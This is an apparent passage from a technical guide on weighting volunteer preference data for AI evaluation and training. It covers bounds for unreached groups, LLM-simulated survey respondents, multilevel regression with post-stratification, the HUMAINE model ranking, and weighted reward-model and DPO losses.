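The model is the least accurate. Among younger people, support for A is 16 points lower among non-graduates than among graduates, so the model subtracts 16 points from the older graduates' 36% and predicts 20% for older non-graduates, whose true figure is 52%. Extrapolation will sometimes be more accurate than merging, but the volunteers' answers cannot show when, because that depends on the pattern in the missing group. The model's prediction can also have a narrow margin of error, because the margin reflects the number of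 volunteers and ignores the possibility that the pattern differs in the missing group.

Restricting the claim to the population that was reached is honest and often sensible. If a site reaches no one who is offline, its operators can report the preferences of adults who use the internet, and weight the data to match the make-up of that smaller population. This may be enough for a developer who wants to represent its users, but a public service that intends to speak for the whole country would no longer be answering its original question.

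### Bounds for a missing tenth

Bounds show what the data imply if the analyst assumes nothing about the missing people. Let $M$ be their share of the population and $m$ the weighted share for A among everyone else. At one extreme none of the missing people prefer A, and at the other all of them do, so the population's share $p$ satisfies

$$(1-M)\,m \;\le\; p \;\le\; (1-M)\,m + M$$

Suppose 10% of adults never go online and the age-weighted figure of 52% describes the other 90%. The lower bound is 0.90 × 52% = 46.8%, and the upper bound adds the missing 10 points to give 56.8%. The gap between the bounds always equals the missing share, so more volunteers can't reduce it. With an effective sample size of 500, chance variation adds about 4 points at each end, widening the range to roughly 43% to 61%.

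The bounds do not determine whether A wins, which matters to a developer who trains on the result. With the starting model and penalty from the first worked example, the trained model would give A 35% of the time at the lower bound and 80% at the upper bound.

A modest assumption can narrow the range a good deal. If the analyst assumes that offline adults' support for A is within 20 points of everyone else's, their support lies between 32% and 72%, and the population's lies between 50% and 54%. The analyst can also report how much support among offline adults would give A a majority, which here is anything above 32%, and let readers judge whether that is likely. If the two answers were about whether to close bank branches, for example, offline adults might well differ from everyone else by more than 20 points.

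### Simulated respondents

Some researchers fill gaps in surveys with answers from a language model. They describe a person in the prompt, such as a retired woman of 72 who left school at 15, and ask the model to answer as she would. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, a 2026 paper on the technique, traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 could reproduce the distribution of opinions in a US election study. If this worked for people whom a volunteer site can't reach, it would be a cheap way to fill empty strata.

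Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested how closely simulated answers resemble real ones. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each person to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini using 31 recorded facts, including age, education, health and personal values. The models then answered 15 questions that the respondents had already answered, on topics such as trust, immigration and religion.

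The profiles explained about 19% of the variation in the real answers ($R^2$ = 0.192), but 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Real people who share a profile disagree for reasons that the profile does not record, and most of that disagreement was missing from the simulations. Suchecki and Florès also put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times, but the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among humans that the profiles left unexplained.

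For an empty stratum, the analyst needs the group's average, which a simulation can get right without reproducing individual differences. The lack of variation mainly makes the results look too certain. A more serious problem is that the simulated averages were also wrong, differing from the human average on a typical question by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. For example, a fifth of real respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of simulated ones.

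Half a standard deviation is 25 percentage points on a choice between two answers with support near 50%. An error of that size would move the overall result by 2.5 points if the missing group were 10% of the population, and by nearly 11 points if it were 43%. The survey questions were not comparisons of AI answers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Suchecki and Florès found that the models' answers correlated more strongly with the expected answer for each profile (0.59 and 0.55) than real individuals' answers did (0.44). After subtracting each model's average error on a question, the simulated answers were also closer to the expected answer than real people's were. So the models' answers seem to reflect a fair amount about how groups differ. But the subtraction requires human answers to the same question, and applying it to an empty stratum assumes that the model errs there by the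 same amount as elsewhere. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the findings unfavourable to the models run against his commercial interest.

Some evidence suggests that models err more for the groups that volunteer sites tend to miss. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes 2023 research in which adults aged 65 or older were among the groups whose opinions the models' default answers matched least. Describing a group in the prompt improved the match only modestly, though the researchers did not try this for age groups.

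Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, go further and argue that models do much worse on rare groups. They had models simulate Americans' views on 30 policies. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support were off by an average of 10 points for all respondents and 27 points for Black Republicans, of whom the survey had only 121. But the error for Republicans as a whole was 30 points, so the model seems to have been inaccurate for Republicans in general, and rarity does not explain the error for Black Republicans. In the party-by-party comparison, every model had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. Shor and colleagues also found that reordering the facts in GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompts could change estimated support for a policy by up to 20 points.

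The most favourable results come from models that have much more information about each person. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* cites a study that gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews. The models then predicted people's answers to a standard US survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers when they took the survey again. This doesn't help with an empty stratum, because a developer who can interview someone for two hours can also ask that person to compare some AI answers.

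Suchecki and Florès also describe a study of 57 product surveys in which simulated consumers ranked products almost as reliably as real ones did. Ranking products by their appeal to the general public is easier than estimating the level of support in a group that nobody has surveyed.

Adding simulated people does not make up for these errors. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A random sample of a few dozen people would do about as well on a yes-or-no question. Newer models did not help either. The simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Preferences between two freshly generated AI answers are closer to those new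 questions than to presidential approval, which pollsters measure every week. The report was published through Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, so the authors' interest is the opposite of Florès's.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to limit the false precision. An analyst who treats 5,000 simulated answers as 5,000 people will get a very narrow interval around a figure that may be wrong. The method instead uses human answers to similar questions to set the number of simulated answers, so that the resulting intervals reliably contain the human result. For yes-or-no questions, that number measures how many real respondents the model can replace.

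Simulated answers are more useful when the analyst can check them against some real ones. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, had models rate texts on behalf of different age groups. They then collected a limited number of human ratings and used the gap between the human and model ratings to correct the model's averages. They collected more of these human ratings from the groups for which they expected the model to be least accurate.

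On ratings of offensiveness, GPT-5.2's confidence intervals contained the true group average 13% of the time when the model received only a description of the rater, and 95% of the time with the correction. For people aged 50 or over, the correction reduced the average error from 28 points to 5, with only about 26 human ratings from that age group. Aiming the ratings at difficult groups raised the average error across all age groups to 6.0 points, compared with 3.9 when Mehrotra and colleagues chose raters at random. On politeness, the uncorrected model was nearly as accurate on average as the corrected versions.

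A developer could use this method to get more information from a few dozen real raters in a thin stratum. An empty stratum has no human ratings for measuring the model's error, so a simulated figure is one more assumption about the missing people, and the analyst should report it alongside the bounds.

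## Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is a compromise between merging a stratum that has few votes with a larger one, which assumes that their members vote alike, and keeping it separate, which relies on those few votes alone. MRP moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the estimates for the other groups, with larger shifts for smaller groups.

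### The two steps

The analyst first fits a model that predicts a person's preference from their characteristics. With age, education and region, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + a_{\text{age}} + a_{\text{edu}} + a_{\text{region}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person prefers answer A. The left-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A, which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about −1 at 27%. The baseline is $\mu$, and each $a$ is the amount that a category, such as "35 to 54", adds or subtracts.

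So far this is ordinary logistic regression. The model becomes multilevel through an extra assumption, that the effects of all the age bands come from one bell-shaped distribution centred on zero:

$$a_{\text{age}} \sim N(0, \sigma_{\text{age}}^2)$$

Education and region each have their own distribution. The software estimates the spread $\sigma_{\text{age}}$ from the votes. If all the age bands vote similarly, the estimated spread is small and the software pulls every band's effect close to zero. If they differ a lot, it changes the effects little.

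The second step is post-stratification. The analyst uses the model to predict the share for A in every stratum, $\hat p_s$, and averages the predictions by the number of people $N_s$ whom each stratum contains in the population:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_s N_s\, \hat p_s}{\sum_s N_s}$$

The same predictions serve for subgroups. To estimate what women prefer, the analyst averages over the women's strata only.

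### Partial pooling in numbers

Statisticians call the pull towards other groups partial pooling. For a simple example on the percentage scale with a single set of groups, suppose that A has 60% support overall but only 30% among raters from one group. Suppose also that individual votes within a group have a variance of 0.25, and that the groups' true shares vary around the overall mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

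The analyst has two guesses at this group's true share. One is the group's own average, which has a variance of 0.25/$n$ if $n$ of its members voted. The other is the overall mean, which has a variance of 0.1² = 0.01 as a guess about any one group. The best combination weights each guess by one over its variance:

$$\hat m = \frac{\frac{n}{0.25} \times 0.30 + \frac{1}{0.1^2} \times 0.60}{\frac{n}{0.25} + \frac{1}{0.1^2}}$$

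With 10 raters, the two weights are 40 and 100, and the estimate is about 51%. With 200 raters, the weights are 800 and 100, and the estimate is about 33%.

| Raters in the group | Weight on the group's own votes | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 29% | 51% |
| 25 | 50% | 45% |
| 200 | 89% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 31% |

Lecture notes from the University of Toronto make the same point about measurements in different counties. The estimate for a county with 30 measurements should rely mainly on those measurements, and the estimate for a county with none has to rely entirely on the overall mean. The spread between groups matters as much as the number of raters. If the groups typically differed by 5 points instead of 10, the estimate for ten raters would be 57%, and if they differed by 20 points, it would be 42%.

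### A small group with unusual views

Ten raters may produce a figure of 30% by chance or because their group really disagrees with everyone else. Partial pooling treats any such result as partly due to chance, which is right on average. Across many groups with ten raters each, it cuts the typical error from 16 points to 8.

The average hides the harm to groups furthest from the mean. If only 30% of a group truly prefer A, estimates from ten raters will centre on 51%, and the typical error rises to about 22 points. Pooling improves the estimate for a group with ten raters when the group's true share is within about 21 points of the overall mean, and worsens it otherwise. If the assumed distribution is right, about 97% of groups fall within that range. The rest will appear much more like the majority than they are, and volunteer data make this more likely for groups that seldom take part.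 An estimate of 51% from ten raters is therefore poor evidence that a group is evenly split. The effect on the population estimate is usually small. If the group makes up 5% of the population, an error of 21 points moves the total by about 1 point.

One remedy is to pull the group's estimate towards a prediction based on the group's characteristics instead of the overall mean. Suppose that support for A is lower in groups that use AI less, and that this pattern predicts 40% for the group, with true shares typically 5 points away from such predictions. The estimate from the same ten raters is then 39%. The model can also use the order of characteristics such as age. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023) links the effect of each age band to that of the band next to it, so if a sample has few people over 65, the estimate for them draws mostly on people aged 55 to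 64. Cerina and Duch warn that excessive pooling can produce intervals that miss the truth too often.

A model can also go wrong by ignoring combinations of characteristics. In the invented sample of 1,000 volunteers, graduates are more likely than non-graduates to prefer A among younger people and less likely among older people. A least-squares model with one effect for age and one for a degree can't represent this reversal. It predicts 32% support for A among older non-graduates, although 52% of them chose A. It estimates population support for A at 48.3%, when the correct figure is 55.4%. Even raking came closer, at 53.1%.

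Suppose the analyst adds a separate deviation for each of the four strata and pools these deviations, assuming that they are typically 10 points in size. The estimate for older non-graduates rises to 49%, and the population estimate rises to 54.2%. The analyst would have to choose the 10 points by judgement, because four strata are too few to estimate the spread of the deviations. With dozens of strata, the analyst can estimate it from the data.

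### The Xbox election study

The best-known success of MRP with volunteers is *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), which Mercer and Gelman discussed in their exchange about Pew's results. The researchers polled users of the Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with about 52% of the two-party vote.

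When people first took part, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combining these eight characteristics produced 176,256 strata, with an average of about two respondents each. Wang and colleagues fitted one multilevel model to predict whether a person supported either of the main candidates and another to predict which one. Both models included each state's previous presidential vote, so estimates for states with few respondents moved towards those states' past voting and not just towards the national average.

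The population shares had to come from a source that recorded party as well as demographics, which the government's Current Population Survey does not. They came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. These figures missed four years of demographic change, but using them meant that the forecast could have been made at the time.

On the day before the election, the adjusted national figure was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points and the median 1.8. Even for women aged 65 or over, an unlikely group to survey through a games console, the adjusted estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, close to the exit poll's 48.5%.

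As Mercer argued, variables such as party and past vote probably explain much of this success. Most Americans vote for the party they identify with, so moderate Democrats who had voted for Obama in 2008 are likely to have voted much the same way whether or not they were gamers. Ignorable participation is therefore far more plausible than it would be with age and sex alone. The errors fit this explanation. Among the 30 largest subgroups defined by two characteristics, the estimates for Democrats and Republicans were all within 2 points of the exit poll. The largest error was 7 points, for white moderates, and the error for white independents was 5 points.

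Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) used the same panel and found that much of the apparent movement in the polls disappeared when they adjusted for party as well as demographics. That part of the movement had come from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded, not from people changing their minds.

Preferences between AI answers have no predictor comparable to past vote. A developer could try to create one by asking both the volunteers and the reference sample to judge the same few comparisons, then using those choices as a characteristic in the model. This would resemble adjusting for past vote only if choices on these comparisons predict choices on the others.

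### Weak predictors and small groups

MRP can perform badly even when the sample is random. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, took 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans, and treated the respondents as the population. For each question they drew 200 random samples of 1,500 people, used MRP to estimate opinion in every state, and compared the estimates with the true state figures.

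The average correlation between the estimates and the truth ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56. It averaged 0.81 for questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, and 0.51 for the rest. Those three topics accounted for four of the eight questions in two earlier studies with more favourable results, but only 13 of the 89 questions here.

Most of the variation came from differences in how well the state characteristics in the model (presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives) predicted opinion in each state, and in how much opinion differed between states compared with within them. When Buttice and Highton simulated data with low values of both, the average correlation was 0.17, and with high values of both it was 0.87. The individual characteristics in the model (age, education, sex and race) made little difference. Most states had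 too few respondents to estimate their opinion from those responses alone, so without good predictors a state's estimate ended up near the overall mean.

The intervals around the estimates were also unreliable. In the simulation with the best correlations, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 79% of the time. An analyst with a single sample can't measure how strong the state predictors are, and so can't tell from the output when the estimates are poor. Increasing the sample to 3,000 people hardly helped, but increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75.

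Simple state averages did even worse, so these results are not a reason to abandon MRP. The results also concern differences between small groups. Errors for separate groups partly cancel in a population total, so they matter less to a developer who wants one national figure than to one who wants a ranking of models for each region.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* reports a similar result for volunteers. After the exchange with Gelman, Pew applied MRP to the four benchmarks on which its opt-in samples had been most biased. It used the same demographic and political variables as before and samples of 2,000. For the whole population, MRP and raking removed the same amount of bias and had similar margins of error.

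For Hispanic respondents, MRP removed 12 points more bias than raking on whether people had voted in 2012, and it reduced the margin of error from about 7 points to 4. The sample contained 17 points too many registered voters overall, but 36 points too many among Hispanic people. Raking corrected the overall total but left registration among Hispanic people 14 points too high. MRP did better because it used the population share of each combination of characteristics, such as being Hispanic and registered to vote. When Pew Research Center raked on registration within each ethnic group, most of MRP's advantage disappeared. Raking was more accurate for some other groups, including white people and those with no education beyond high school.

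### HUMAINE

HUMAINE is the largest application of these ideas to AI preferences so far, and is the project in which Petrova found that age is the main source of demographic disagreement about models. Petrova and her co-authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. They criticise leaderboards that let anyone vote and recommend recruited samples, which Prolific sells.

They paid 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They aimed to recruit from 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. These strata overlap, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three of them. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall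 and on four separate qualities such as communication style. The team used an AI model to check participants for carelessness and removed fewer than 1.6% of them.

The analysis uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. "Hierarchical" is another word for multilevel, and Davidson's version of Bradley–Terry allows for ties. Each AI model $i$ has a baseline skill $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_i$ for each group of raters. For a rater in a given age band, ethnic group and political group, the advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ is

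$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta_i - \Delta_j), \qquad \Delta_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{eth}} + u_i^{\text{pol}}$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of a win for $i$ and of a tie are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

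where $\nu$ sets how often people declare a tie. For two evenly matched models, a $\nu$ of 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time. If $\eta$ is then 0.3, model $i$ wins 58% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 32%.

The model partially pools the adjustments for each characteristic by giving them a shared spread $\tau$, which the software estimates from the votes. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's own account of the project, explains that a consistent pattern across age groups produces a large $\tau$ and large age adjustments, while a weak pattern shrinks them towards zero. The prior mean of $\tau$ is only 1/12, so the model is more likely to understate differences between groups than to exaggerate them. A single regression covers all 378 possible pairs of AI models, which removes the usual objection that MRP needs a separate regression for every question.

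The last step replaces the participants' mix of groups with the population's:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \left( \sum_g w_g^{\text{age}} u_{i,g}^{\text{age}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{eth}} u_{i,g}^{\text{eth}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{pol}} u_{i,g}^{\text{pol}} \right)$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population. Petrova and her colleagues describe all these shares as census data, although neither country's census includes questions about politics. They use the adjusted skills to compute each model's expected points against all the others, with 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

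Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Older people declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% in the youngest group.

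Ranks can exaggerate disagreement, because many of the lower models had nearly equal scores and a tiny change in score can move a model several places. That would inflate all three averages, so the larger figure for age is probably real. The order of the other two is less certain, because Prolific's account of an earlier version of the data described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. Prolific also found that the differences were too small to change the top of the ranking fundamentally. Because participants chose their own topics, the age effect may partly reflect what younger and older people asked about.

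The adjustment leaves out education, gender and how often people use AI. Prolific's members have all signed up to do paid tasks online, and weighting on age, ethnicity and politics does little to correct for that.

### Why separate totals are enough

MRP usually requires the population share of every combination of characteristics, as it did in the Xbox study. HUMAINE needs only separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics, because its model adds their effects together. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

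$$\sum_{a,e,q} P_{a,e,q}\,(u_a + u_e + u_q) = \sum_a P_a u_a + \sum_e P_e u_e + \sum_q P_q u_q$$

Here $P_{a,e,q}$ is the population share of one combination of age band, ethnic group and political group, and $P_a$, $P_e$ and $P_q$ are the population shares of each age band, ethnic group and political group separately. For example, suppose being under 35 adds 0.4 to a model's score and having a degree adds 0.2. If 40% of people are under 35 and 35% have a degree, the average addition is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.23, regardless of how many people under 35 have a degree.

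The convenience depends on the effects being additive. Petrova and her colleagues tested this on tie rates by measuring how far each combination of two characteristics departed from the sum of their separate effects. In the US, these departures accounted for 7% of the variation for age and politics and 41% for age and ethnicity. In the UK, they accounted for 50% for politics and ethnicity. Some British combinations had very few observations, with only 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK, so part of the 50% is probably noise. The test is also indirect, because two groups can declare ties equally often and still prefer different models.

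The team kept the additive model because it is easier to interpret and because almost half of the three-way combinations had fewer than 100 observations. Those small counts are a good reason to leave out three-way effects, but a weaker reason to leave out effects for pairs of characteristics, which typically had 400 to 650 observations per combination. Partial pooling is designed to handle sparse data, and Pew included pairs of demographic characteristics in its model with only 2,000 people.

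Once a model includes combinations of characteristics, the analyst needs their population shares. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Extending the Use and Prediction Precision of Subnational Public Opinion Estimation*, introduced a version of MRP for cases with no detailed census table. In its simplest form, the analyst multiplies the share for each characteristic as if the characteristics were unrelated. For the invented sample, this puts younger graduates at 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% of the population, when the true figure is 18%. Applying the multiplied shares to each stratum's actual votes gives an estimate for A of 54.1% instead of 55.4%. Cerina and Duch used the same technique to add people's 2016 vote to American census data.

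### Averaging scores and averaging probabilities

Separate totals give the right average score, but the average score does not give the right share of votes. Suppose 70% of people have log-odds of −1 for answer A, and 30% have log-odds of +3. The average is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.2, which corresponds to 55% support. But log-odds of −1 mean a 26.9% chance of choosing A, and log-odds of +3 mean a 95.3% chance, so the actual support is

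$$0.7 \times 26.9\% + 0.3 \times 95.3\% = 47.4\%$$

A has the higher average score but loses the vote. The two calculations differ because the curve that turns scores into probabilities flattens near 0% and 100%. Raising the log-odds from 2 to 3 increases the average score as much as raising them from 0 to 1, but adds far fewer votes.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to the population's votes would match A's 47.4% share and put A's score 0.10 below B's. With the starting model and penalty from the first worked example, a model trained on those scores would produce A 37% of the time. A model trained on the average score of 0.2 would produce A 73% of the time.

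*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that the average score is the better target. In one of its examples, a third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average score, yet they beat each of the other two in a vote by 50.3% to 49.7%.

 

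The same split appears in real survey data. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and others from 5,101 Americans' answers about how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. The top answer by Borda count, which an ordinary fit follows, was only the second or third choice of each group. The top answer by average score was "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice.

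Their argument treats a score as a measure of how strongly people feel, but a group's votes may not measure that. If 95% of a group's votes are for A, every member may strongly prefer A and occasionally choose B by mistake. Or 19 in 20 members may always choose A, even if they prefer it only slightly, and the rest always choose B. The group's log-odds are about +3 in both cases, but in the second they reflect agreement within the group rather than strength of feeling. Averaging scores would then give extra influence to groups whose members agree. One vote per person can't distinguish the two cases, but repeated votes by the same people on the same pair could.

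To estimate the share of the population that prefers A, an analyst should therefore convert each stratum's score into a probability before averaging. This requires the population share of every combination, even if the model is additive. HUMAINE averages the scores first, so its expected points are not exactly those that a vote of the whole population would produce. The error is probably small, because its groups differ much less than the two in the example. If a model's advantage $\eta$ were 0.5 in half the population and −0.1 in the other half, the average score would imply that it wins 59.9% of comparisons, ignoring ties, but it would actually win 59.1%.

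## Training a model on weighted preferences

HUMAINE's adjusted scores rank 28 existing models. A developer training a new model needs it to handle prompts and answers that nobody has compared yet, so the weights have to be part of the training. They go into the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### The weighted loss

For comparison $j$, let $x_j$ be the prompt, $y_j^+$ the answer that the rater chose and $y_j^-$ the one the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the margin $m_j$, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one:

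$$\ell_j = \log\left(1 + e^{-m_j}\right), \qquad m_j = r(x_j, y_j^+) - r(x_j, y_j^-)$$

The loss is close to zero when the model strongly agrees with the rater and large when it strongly disagrees. A weighted reward model minimises

$$\frac{\sum_j \omega_j\, \ell_j}{\sum_j \omega_j}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{w_i}{N_i}$$

where $i$ is the rater who made comparison $j$ and $N_i$ is, as before, that rater's number of comparisons. DPO uses the same loss with a different margin:

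$$m_j = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y_j^+ \mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j^+ \mid x_j)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_j^- \mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j^- \mid x_j)} \right)$$

Under both methods, the strength with which a comparison pulls on the model is proportional to

$$\frac{\omega_j}{1 + e^{m_j}}$$

A comparison's effect on training is its weight, which depends on who voted, divided by a term that grows as the model fits the vote better. A comparison that the model already fits easily therefore has almost no effect, whatever its weight.

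When people disagree about the same pair of answers, their votes push the model's scores in opposite directions. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes how this skews DPO towards the majority. In its tests, the margins for minority votes were negative and kept falling during training. Weighting the votes changes the gap in scores at which the two sides balance. If the votes for A have a total weight of 520 and those for B have 480, that gap is log(520/480), or 0.08, as in the first worked example.

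Wojtowicz and colleagues offer another interpretation of the weights, using a simplified model of preferences. If each rater always makes the same choice when given the same options, and the weights are the same for every prompt, pooled training has the same average effect as picking one rater at random to make the decisions, with probability proportional to weight. A volunteer with a weight of 3 is then six times as likely to be picked as one with a weight of 0.5.

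The same loss can also weight preferences by reliability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves and to items where the question's wording changes the answer. A developer can multiply these weights by population weights, but should then recompute the population weights because multiplying can change each group's share of the total weight. For example, if the reliability weights averaged 0.5 for older volunteers and 1 for younger ones, the older group's share would fall from 60% to 43%.

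### Normalising within each batch

Training proceeds in small batches of comparisons, and the total weight varies from batch to batch. Sana and colleagues therefore divide each batch's weighted loss by that batch's own total weight:

$$\frac{\sum_{b \in \text{batch}} \omega_b\, \ell_b}{\sum_{b \in \text{batch}} \omega_b}$$

This keeps the steps about as large as in unweighted training, but it also weakens the weights. In a batch of one comparison, the weight cancels. In a larger batch with no older volunteers, younger people have all the influence, and a later batch with many older volunteers can't make up for it. The age weights in the invented sample should give older people 60% of the influence, but their average share depends on the batch size as follows.

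| Comparisons per batch | Average share of weight for people 35 or over |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 8 | 51% |
| 32 | 58% |

Dividing every batch by the same constant, such as the average batch weight across the whole dataset, avoids this bias but makes the steps vary more in size.

### Weights, draws and copies

Instead of weighting the loss, a developer can resample the data, drawing each comparison with probability proportional to $\omega_j$ and counting all draws equally. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that both methods move the model in the same direction on average, but weighting can produce much more erratic steps. Let $a_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $f_g$ its share of the sample. If all comparisons produce gradients of about the same size, the average squared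 size of a step on a single comparison is proportional to $\sum_g a_g^2 / f_g$ under weighting and to 1 under resampling. For the age weights, the sum is 0.16/0.8 + 0.36/0.2 = 2, which is also the factor by which those weights reduce the effective sample size.

An and colleagues show how weighting can fail, using a model with one parameter and a loss with two low points, at −1 and 1. The group that pulls towards 1 is 60% of the population but 10% of the sample, so each of its examples has a weight of 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, an unweighted step on one of these examples takes the model halfway to 1. A weighted step moves it three times the distance to 1, so it ends up twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, five weighted steps take the model to −2.2, and it then settles at −1, the wrong solution. A smaller learning rate makes this less likely, but in another constructed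 example weighting still failed at a learning rate of 0.12.

Resampling makes the steps steadier but adds no information, since the extra draws come from the same 200 older volunteers. The developer could also make older people 60% of the sample by discarding data, but this would mean keeping only 133 of the 800 younger volunteers. That leaves 333 people, fewer than the effective sample size of 500 under weighting. *RLBFF* (2025) reports the effect of discarding data on one reward model trained on yes-or-no judgements about separate principles. The researchers removed examples until the two answers were equally common for each principle, which kept slightly under half the data. The model's score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on one benchmark, RM-Bench, and stayed at 76.3 on another, JudgeBench.

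Replication copies each example a whole number of times according to its weight, so it works with any training software. Doubling the age weights of 0.5 and 3 gives one and six copies. Rounding the raked weights from the invented sample (0.22, 0.97, 1.61 and 7.18) gives 0, 1, 2 and 7 copies, which deletes all 500 younger graduates. Multiplying them by 5 before rounding gives 1, 5, 8 and 36 copies. In the resulting dataset of 5,000 rows, 40% come from people under 35 and 34% from people with a degree, close to the targets of 40% and 35%. The developer should split the data into training and test sets before copying, so that copies of the same example don't end up in both.

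### When a network ignores the weights

On a site where visitors write their own prompts, usually only one person judges each pair of answers. The weighted share of votes for the chosen answer is then 100%, whether that person's weight is 0.5 or 8.6. The weights still affect a simple model, because improving its fit to one vote can worsen its fit to another. A large network may be able to fit every vote, in which case weighting does not change which votes it fits.

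Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this in image and text classifiers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), most weights no longer had an effect. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points (78%). Removing examples from one class did change the finished network, and weighting the loss did not undo the change.

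The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. Once a model fits a comparison well, the loss is approximately $e^{-m_j}$, and multiplying it by a weight gives

$$\omega_j\, e^{-m_j} = e^{-(m_j - \log \omega_j)}$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from the margin (1.8 for a weight of 6). This matters a lot when margins are around 1 but hardly at all when they are around 50. If the model can fit every comparison, it can always reduce the loss by increasing all its margins, so the weights matter less as training continues.

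Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explained the end point geometrically. A linear classifier that can separate its training examples perfectly converges to the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two classes. Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to adding copies of it at the same point, so the widest gap stays the same. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analyzed the effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to very wide networks and to methods that keep adjusting the weights during training. They also proved that penalizing large parameters helps only if the penalty is strong enough to make the model fit its training data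 clearly worse.

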